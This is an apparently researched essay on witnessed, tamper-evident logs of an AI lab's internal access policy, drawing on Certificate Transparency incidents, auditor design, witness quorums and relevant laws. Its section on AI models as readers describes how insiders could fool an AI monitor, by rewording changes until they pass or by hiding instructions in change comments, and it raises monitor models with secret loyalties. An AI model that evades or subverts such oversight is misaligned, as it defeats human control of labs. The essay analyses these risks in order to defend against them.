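The first public warning in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve certificates, some within minutes of issuing them, but the oldest of the other three had been valid for 100 days. Cloudflare then received two reports through its scheme for disclosing security flaws, but staff misclassified both. On 3 September, Youfu Zhang wrote to a Mozilla mailing list. Cloudflare's team saw this message and declared an incident 69 minutes later, and Fina revoked the remaining certificates the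 next morning.

Cloudflare's own monitoring fell short, even though the company runs Certificate Transparency logs and offers customers a service that alerts them to wrongly issued certificates. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses and didn't filter well enough, and its staff couldn't keep up with reviewing so many certificates by hand. The alerts were so noisy that Cloudflare had not switched them on for all of its own domains.

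Other participants in the discussion found more problems within about a day of Zhang's message. They pointed out a suspicious Fina certificate for an address assigned to Oracle, and others for internal addresses and for names containing spaces.

Some website operators don't read Certificate Transparency logs at all. In 2023, somebody intercepted traffic to the messaging service jabber.ru for up to six months, and the operators found out because the interceptor's certificate had expired, according to The Record. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* notes that the operators might have detected the attack by watching the logs for certificates they had not requested.

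### What hired monitors missed

Reading every certificate log means processing a lot of data. In 2018, even the smallest set of logs that a reliable monitor could follow grew by about 28 gigabytes a day, according to *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019). Most website owners therefore rely on services that read the logs for them. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) describes how such a service might email a domain's owner whenever a new certificate for the domain appears.

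Li and colleagues searched five services for the certificates of 6,000 websites. They had no complete list to compare the results with, so they pooled the certificates from all five and counted how many each service lacked. For the 1,000 most popular sites, the services missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the pooled certificates. For less popular sites, the figure ranged from 0.1% to 22.2%, depending on the service and the sites' popularity. The true figures may be higher, because the pool excluded any certificate that all five had missed.

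Some services had fallen behind, and one had left certain records unprocessed for over a year. Others appeared to have lost records during interruptions, mishandled precertificates, or limited the number of results. Following more logs didn't necessarily help, since SSLMate followed more logs than two of its rivals did but missed more certificates.

*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test, run every day for 52 days in early 2020 with six services and 3,996 domains. Depending on the service, between 8.4% and 65.7% of the 964,050 certificates in the pool were missing from its results at some point.

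Many of these certificates did appear later. The most complete service, crt.sh, eventually returned all of them, nearly always within six days. Facebook's service never returned about 40% of the pool during the trial, mostly because it lost certificates when a list of results filled more than one page. On another service, Entrust Search, some new certificates took 51 days to appear.

An attacker could have exploited some of the faults. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a search for "www.facebook.com" would have missed a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", although both names lead to the same website.

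These results are too old to describe today's services. Google's service had already closed when Sun and colleagues published their paper, and Meta's *Version 24.0* (2025) announced the end of Facebook's in October 2025. Cloudflare promised to fix its three shortcomings and launched a public dashboard of certificate activity later in September 2025.

The logs are also changing format. Let's Encrypt (2025) scheduled its older logs to close in February 2026, leaving only logs in a newer format that operators can publish as ordinary files. In *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a discussion that Valsorda started in 2026, one participant said that the newer logs usually publish entries within a minute and are much easier for Mozilla's software to follow. But some readers may be slow to switch. MerkleMap, a certificate search service, objects to the new format in *Static Certificate Transparency*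 and discusses supporting it only as a possibility.

An AI lab's log would be small enough to avoid incomplete results. Even at 50 changes a day, it would grow by only 18,250 entries a year, so an auditor could download them all and use a cosigned checkpoint to confirm that none was missing.

### Why access rules are harder to judge

Whoever runs an internet address can easily judge a certificate for it. Cloudflare knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognize any other certificate for its address as unauthorized. The Fina certificates also named a fictional company and unregistered domains.

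Version 4 names three real executives, a real model and a plausible reason, and nothing in it is as obviously false. To decide whether it was proper, a reader would have to find out whether the security flaw existed, whether the executives needed the model to fix it, and why the work required switching off monitoring.

Members of the public can't answer these questions because the commitments hide the policy text from them. An auditor who has the text still has to work out what a change does. Removing an approver might weaken a rule, or it might just mean that someone has left the company.

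The board could make this easier by approving a short list of limits in advance. For example, it could require that two people approve any use of an unreleased model, that everyone be monitored, and that every exception expire within a day. Version 4 breaks all three, so a reader could report it without deciding whether the executives had a good reason. The lab should also log changes to the limits, or an executive could relax them first.

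The lab could also link each new permission to the request that led to it. A reader could then look for permissions that nobody had requested, much as Cloudflare could look for certificates it hadn't ordered. This would expose an administrator acting alone, but not executives who had submitted a request and got a colleague to approve it.

### Who could judge a change?

The lab's own security staff are probably the best readers. They can see the full text on the day of the change, they understand how the groups and permissions fit together, and they may know that nobody was working on a security flaw on 3 March. But they usually work for the executives whose access they would be questioning. At least one of them should report directly to the board, and the executives should not be able to dismiss that person without the board's consent.

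An outside auditor depends less on the executives' goodwill. An auditor with a legal or contractual right to every text and salt could read the same changes as the security staff. But the auditor would know less about the lab's daily work and have to ask more questions, so the lab should name somebody who must answer them promptly.

Board members can demand an explanation from the chief executive, but few have time to read membership lists. They could receive an immediate note about any change that breaks one of their limits, and a monthly list of every exception, including those that have already ended. With only the monthly list, they would still have learned about version 4 by early April.

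Employees could see every change that affects their own access or duties. Like the owner of a domain, they know what they asked for. Anyone who found themselves newly listed as a project member, or as the approver of a change they had never seen, could report it.

Version 4 would be harder for employees to catch, because the people who gained access wanted it. But the change also took away the second approver's role. If the lab had been required to notify everyone who lost a power to approve or monitor something, at least one person with no stake in the exception would have heard about it on 3 March. That person might still be afraid to object, so the notice should explain how to contact the auditor directly.

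The lab could also try to leave somebody out of the notifications. To prevent this, it could give each employee a code number, put the notices for each version in a small hash tree in order of code, and log the root. An employee with no notice would receive the notices on either side of where theirs would have been, with the names and contents hidden. The inclusion proofs for these two notices would show that they were adjacent, so there could be no notice in between. The auditor would have to check that the lab had sorted the notices correctly and included everyone affected.

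### Alerts for defined changes

Software can pick out many dangerous changes without understanding the reasons for them. The auditor's software would compare each version with the one before it and send an alert if it found a change on an agreed list. With the board's limits above, versions 4 and 7 of the invented lab's policy would trigger different alerts:

| Change that triggers an alert | Version 4 | Version 7 |
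|---|---|---|
| A rule requires fewer approvals, or an approver disappears | Yes | No |
| The lab reduces or stops monitoring of an account | Yes | No |
| Somebody gains the power to waive monitoring | No | Yes |
| An exception lasts longer than a day | Yes | No |
| A model's label changes | No | No |
| The witness list, the alerts or their recipients change | No | No |

Software that checked only whether monitoring was on would miss version 7, which leaves monitoring on but lets the chief executive waive it. The list therefore has to cover changes to who can weaken a rule later, as well as changes that weaken it immediately.

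The alerts should go to at least two people, one of them outside the lab. If the lab's own software produced the only alerts, an administrator could switch them off before changing a rule. The auditor should run a separate copy of the software, using the texts and salts that the lab provides with each entry.

With hourly checkpoints, an alert about version 4 could reach the auditor soon after 09:00 on 3 March, but the executives would already have access. The lab could prevent this with a 24-hour delay on any change that weakens supervision, unless a board member or the auditor approves it sooner. A reader could then object in time to stop the change. The lab would need someone on call who could approve an emergency change in the middle of the night.

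Too many alerts would recreate Cloudflare's problem. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* discusses a smaller example, in which a certificate log's early shutdown set off needless alarms in monitoring software. One participant warned that such alarms lose their value as a sign that a monitor may be missing certificates. A lab should reserve immediate alerts for changes that weaken supervision or widen access to the most dangerous models, and have people check a sample of the other changes.

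### AI models as readers

An AI model could read the changes that a fixed list of alerts doesn't cover. It could explain in plain language who gains access, trace permissions through several groups, and detect when a written rule conflicts with the policy code. At five minutes each, 50 changes a day would take a person more than four hours to read, while a model could read them all as they arrived.

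The security company Socket reports that its AI scanner identified the malicious Go package that had gone undetected for more than three years. The scanner also described suspicious behaviour in the code, including continuous attempts to make a connection. This is encouraging, but it is a vendor's account of one success, and it doesn't show how many malicious packages the scanner misses or how many harmless ones it flags. Malicious code also often contains visible clues, whereas version 4 might look like an ordinary exception to anyone who didn't know the circumstances.

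Even a model that rarely makes mistakes can raise mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless changes and the lab makes 50 changes a day, it will raise about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If three improper changes were also made that year and the model caught them all, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. An auditor could manage one alarm a day, but only if they kept investigating after months of false ones.

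The auditor could estimate how often the model misses improper changes by testing it on copies of real policy versions, each with one such change added. If the model caught all the changes in a test of 60, the auditor could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 5% of similar ones. This estimate would not apply to changes designed to deceive the model.

An insider who could use the same model might rewrite a change repeatedly until the model stopped flagging it. They could also hide instructions to the model in the stated reason for the change or in a comment in the policy code. The auditor should therefore keep the model's exact instructions private, and the fixed alerts should apply regardless of the model's output.

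Control of the model matters as much as how well it reads the log. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its centralised records for signs of misconduct. If a lab runs such a model itself, its executives may be able to replace the model, change its instructions, or suppress its warnings. The model could also have secret loyalties, a danger Forethought describes. If it were loyal to the chief executive, it could overlook the chief executive's exceptions.

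An outside auditor could avoid some of these problems by using a model from a different developer. But sending one lab's complete access policy to a competitor's servers would create a security risk. The auditor could instead run a model with publicly available weights on its own computers, even if that model were less capable than the lab's best. The auditor should also record which model and instructions it used for each review, so that others can repeat it.

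### Checking that somebody is reading

A board that never hears from its auditor can't tell whether the policy is sound or the auditor has stopped reading. Li and colleagues suggest testing certificate monitors by regularly issuing certificates for test domains and checking whether each monitor finds them. A board could test its auditor in a similar way by arranging a harmless change, such as giving a dummy account unmonitored access to a folder containing a fake model, and measuring how long the auditor takes to report it. The lab would have to log the test like any other change, and only the board and the few staff who set it up should know about it in advance.

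Sun and colleagues suggest comparing several monitors, because one may find what another misses. A lab could give two auditors the same texts and ask each for a list of the changes they consider improper. If only one lists version 4, the board should ask the other why. Two auditors who used the same AI model might make the same mistake, so they should use different models.

The auditor could also sign a receipt for each version, stating when they read it and whether they objected. Treitz and Künnemann sketch similar receipts for certificate monitors. In June, the board member could ask for the auditor's receipt for version 4. A receipt dated 3 March with no objection would show that the auditor had accepted the exception, and a missing receipt would suggest that nobody had read that version.

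## Who could be a witness for an AI lab, and what would follow from a discrepancy?

The best witnesses for an AI lab would be organisations in several countries that it does not pay, such as university libraries and non-profits. If the lab signed two conflicting histories, anyone could verify the evidence against it. The consequences would depend on who was able and willing to punish the lab. Browser makers can punish the companies that issue website certificates, but nobody has quite the same power over an AI lab.

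### The candidates

Witnessing takes so little work that almost any candidate could do it. The candidates differ more in who could put pressure on them, how long they would last, and what they could do about a bad checkpoint.

| Candidate | Independence from the lab | Likely permanence | Cost | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer network | High | Uncertain | Very low | Publicity |
| Rival lab | High, but with its own motives | While it stays in business | Very low | Publicity |
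| Cloud provider | Low if it invests in the lab | High | Very low | Could suspend service |
| Government institute | High, unless ministers favour the lab | Depends on politics | Low | Can alert ministers |
| External auditor | Limited, because the lab pays | Length of the contract | High if it also reads the policy | Critical report |
| Embedded evaluator | Limited, because the lab grants access | Length of the agreement | High if it also reads the policy | Published findings |
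| University | High, unless the lab funds it | Very high | Very low | Publicity |
| Court | High | Very high | High | Orders and penalties, if somebody sues |

Volunteers have the most experience of witnessing. Transparency.dev spreads its devices among custodians partly to reduce the risk of coercion. But volunteers may lose interest, and a court might need a lab's policy history 20 years from now. A university library is more likely to still exist then, although its staff would have to keep a program running rather than just file papers.

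A rival lab has a strong incentive to watch for cheating, but also to cause trouble, for instance by refusing to cosign during a competitor's product launch. Cloud providers are often too close to the labs. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI.

The UK AI Security Institute already tests unreleased models, but it relies on developers' cooperation because it has no legal power to demand access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a witness, the institute would need only checkpoints and proofs from a lab, which is less than it needs to test a model.

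External auditors and embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, would understand the policy best, but the lab can end their contracts or withdraw their access. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but they can have some other commercial ties to it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

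A lab can also pressure the staff who talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

Courts are poor candidates because no ordinary court would cosign a checkpoint every hour. They are more useful as a place to present the evidence that other witnesses have kept.

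### Testing a quorum of seven

Suppose the invented lab is American. It names seven witnesses, and readers require cosignatures from any five:

| Witness | Could the lab pressure it? | Could the US government give it orders? |
|---|---|---|
| External auditor in New York | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded evaluator in California | Yes | Yes |
| Rival AI lab in France | Only by making a deal | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
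| Volunteer operator in Sweden | No | No |
| University library in Switzerland | No | No |
| University library in Japan | No | No |

The quorum rule requires five of this group's seven witnesses to cosign a history. If two stop signing, the remaining five can still meet the quorum. The group can also withstand two dishonest witnesses. Two conflicting histories would need ten cosignatures in total, but only a dishonest witness will sign both, so the seven witnesses could supply at most nine.

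*The lab pressures its contractors.* It threatens to replace the auditor and to end the evaluator's access unless they cosign both histories. They give in, which brings the total to nine cosignatures, one fewer than the lab needs.

*The government sides with the lab.* If the US government orders the auditor and the evaluator to cooperate, the total is still nine. But if the British government also instructs its institute to sign both, the lab reaches ten. The two governments could also order all three to stop signing, which would leave only four witnesses and block new grants of access. The lab might then cite the deadlock as a reason to abandon the quorum.

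*Two labs collude.* The French lab agrees to cosign anything the American lab sends it, in return for the same favour. This gives the American lab only eight cosignatures, which is too few. If it also pressures its two contractors, it has three dishonest witnesses and succeeds.

The quorum therefore survives each kind of pressure alone but not every combination. Replacing the embedded evaluator with a third university library, say in Canada, would defeat the last attack. The evaluator could still read the full policy, which makes better use of its expertise. In general, the lab's board should count every witness the lab could influence by any means and keep the total at two or fewer.

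Colluding labs could also keep quiet about each other's failures. The witness protocol lets a witness refuse a bad checkpoint but does not require it to tell anyone, so the lab's agreement with its witnesses should require them to keep any conflicting checkpoint and send it to the board and the other witnesses within a day.

### What a discrepancy proves

The strongest evidence is a pair of conflicting checkpoints of the same size, both signed by the lab. Anyone with the lab's public key can check them in seconds, without trusting the person who supplied them. The checkpoints don't show who used the key, or whether the cause was fraud or a badly restored backup.

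A signed access decision that cites a policy hash missing from the log can be almost as strong, if an attestation backs the signature.

Suppose instead that the lab gives the auditor a text that doesn't match the commitment for version 4. The auditor knows the text is wrong, but a third party can't tell whether the lab sent it or the auditor altered it. The lab should therefore sign every text it hands over. Anyone with the signed text, the entry and its inclusion proof can then confirm that the lab sent a text that doesn't match.

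A refusal to produce a text is weaker evidence. No signature records a refusal, so the lab could claim to have sent a file that the auditor says never arrived. The contract could set a seven-day deadline and the auditor could log a dated request, but a missed deadline would not reveal what version 4 contained. In American federal courts, a judge can presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A lab that claims to have lost a salt by accident might avoid that presumption.

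A missing entry is the weakest evidence, because if an employee recalls a rule that the log doesn't contain, the lab can say the employee misremembered. A screenshot, a message from an executive, or a decision record from the same day would strengthen the employee's claim. An investigator would have to weigh these like any other evidence.

### How browsers punished Symantec

In September 2015, Google learned from the Certificate Transparency logs that Thawte, a certificate brand owned by the security company Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Thawte had issued it on 14 September, and it was valid for one day. Symantec said the certificate came from an internal test and had never left its control, and it dismissed the employees involved.

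Symantec first reported 23 test certificates covering the domains of five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Google searched the logs and found more within minutes. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, as well as 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

In October 2015, Google announced that Symantec would have to log all its new certificates from June 2016, or Google's browser, Chrome, might show warnings on websites that used unlogged ones. It also demanded an outside audit and an explanation of why the first count was so low.

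In January 2017, an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs, including some for example.com, a domain reserved for documentation. The investigation spread to outside companies that Symantec had allowed to check applicants on its behalf. By March, Google's engineers said the problem affected at least 30,000 certificates issued over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and said only 127 were wrongly issued. The two figures measured different things, because a certificate can name its rightful owner even if nobody checked the application properly.

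Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in Symantec's existing certificates. In August 2017, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert's business. Chrome began rejecting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. Mozilla postponed its final step from October to December because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used the certificates.

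Investigators found evidence in the logs that was missing from Symantec's own reports. But Symantec lost its business because browsers could make its product useless without a court's permission. They used the same power against WoSign. The process against Symantec still took more than three years from the first discovery, partly because rejecting its certificates immediately would have broken many websites that had done nothing wrong.

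### Who has comparable power over a lab?

A browser can enforce a decision automatically because it checks a certificate whenever someone opens a secure website. An AI lab, however, can use its own model without anyone else's approval, so punishment for a discrepancy has to come from a regulator, a court, a supplier, customers or the lab's board, unless an outside organisation holds part of the key to the weights.

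The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate their models, and order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories to the code of practice are expected to protect unreleased weights from insiders. The Commission could therefore ask about some internal access rules, but its authority is less certain over a model that a lab never offers in Europe.

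The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) comes closest to a regular inspection. From 2028, AI developers with annual revenues above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor assesses whether the company follows its published safety framework, and must examine its internal controls in detail. The framework must cover risks from internal use of the models and the protection of unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", so an auditor could reasonably ask who had access on 4 March, and under what rule.

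The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company may restrict note-taking and prohibit the auditor from copying or keeping documents. An auditor under these restrictions could read version 4 one year and have no record to check it against the next. A checkpoint would solve this problem without taking any confidential text off the premises, if the company let the auditor keep one.

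The penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher figure is 0.6% of the revenue threshold for the Act's auditing duty. A secret exception would not by itself count as a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or injury. But a company that lied about following its framework could face a penalty, and a conflicting pair of checkpoints might help prove the lie.

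California's two new laws deal with the auditors instead. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising independent verification organisations, but it explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

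Its companion creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from working for the audited company for a year after the audit. The final summary mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could still hope to join the lab soon after approving its rules.

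At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page agreement. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

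The Accord's controls mainly concern what models do, such as entering computer systems unexpectedly. They would cover an executive's access only if the auditor treated it as part of the same problem. The committee may matter more, because directors can demand documents and dismiss a chief executive. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out.

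The same article describes an investigation of leading AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law. The law firm expects the commission to compel executives to testify and produce documents. If a lab had told customers that two people approve every use of an unreleased model, a hidden exception might be evidence of deception. But the commission's chairman is also a vice chair of the president's AI task force, so the commission might not pursue the case if the government favoured the lab.

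Embedded evaluators could see more than most of these authorities. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

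An evaluator with access like an employee's may be able to read a lab's current rules but not last year's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment. A policy history would help evaluators check this. The evaluation method in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is designed for AI models that covertly subvert their developers, not executives who do so. But the method tests a developer's safety claims, so a lab could add a claim about who can waive monitoring.

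Evaluators also have limited time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security consultant objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Automatic alerts about weakened supervision would let such a team spend less time searching.

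| Law or pledge | Could it reach internal access rules? | Can a lab decline? |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Partly, through questions about security | Not if it offers the model in the EU |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, where the framework depends on them | No, above the revenue threshold |
| California SB 813 | Only if the lab hires a recognised organisation | Yes |
| California AB 1405 | No, it regulates auditors | Not applicable |
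| White House Accord | Possibly, through the auditor or board committee | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if the agreed access includes them | Yes |

None of these appears to require a lab to record every version of its internal access policy. The audits in Illinois and the evaluators' agreements are the easiest places to add one, since outsiders already read confidential material under both.

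Suppliers could act faster than any regulator. A cloud provider could suspend the lab's computing power within minutes if its contract allowed, but it would lose a major customer and might reduce the value of its own investment in the lab. Browser makers had less of a conflict of interest over Symantec because they did not depend on its fees and websites could switch to a competitor's certificates.

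Research on a different kind of log suggests that these problems are harder than the cryptography. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, proposes tamper-evident records of how scientists use AI to design biological material. It finds that the necessary technology is mature but identifies three more serious obstacles: nobody is in place to govern the shared infrastructure, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and institutions have little capacity to review the records and act on them.

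Uneven costs would matter less for AI labs, because there are few of them and the largest are rich. The other two obstacles apply directly. Somebody has to choose the witnesses and settle disputes about them, and somebody has to respond when a checkpoint fails. Berke and colleagues recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology. For a lab, that could mean agreeing in writing who investigates a discrepancy, whose access stops during the investigation, and when to tell the regulator.

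### Would the threat of exposure deter an insider?

An insider may leave the record alone if exposure would cost more than the falsification is worth. Let *p* be the chance of exposure, *s* the chance that somebody can still punish the insider by then, *C* the cost of the punishment and *G* the gain from cheating. A purely self-interested insider holds back if:

`p × s × C > G`

Suppose a witnessed log raises the chance of exposure from 10% to 90%. An executive who wants to hide a skipped review might put *s* at 90%, because the board and the courts will still be there next year. The log would then raise the chance of punishment from 9% to 81%. But an executive who expects to control the government within months might put *s* at 5%, so the log would raise the chance of punishment from 0.5% to only 4.5%.

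This objection is serious because the insiders who expect to win soon are also the most dangerous. Someone planning to seize power with AI may not care what a university can prove afterwards. A more reliable log does little to deter them, because the weak point is *s*.

The log could still deter the people whose help the executive needs. An administrator who rewrites a record, or a colleague who signs a false approval, may gain little from the plot and may go to prison if it fails. They may also doubt that it will succeed. The log would deter less if AI systems could do the helpers' work, which is what worries Forethought.

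Deterrence may also work better early, before an opportunist has any plan for a coup. If the board questions a small exception the same day, the executive still has a job and a reputation to lose, which might no longer be true after a few months of unmonitored use.

The threat of exposure could also lead a determined insider to bypass the log by using a separate copy of the model. Measures that prevent or delay access are more useful against such a person than the prospect of punishment. A 24-hour wait before any weakening of supervision works even if the insider doesn't fear punishment, provided the enforcement point applies it and somebody is prepared to object. An annual audit would probably come too late to stop an insider who needed the model for only a few weeks.
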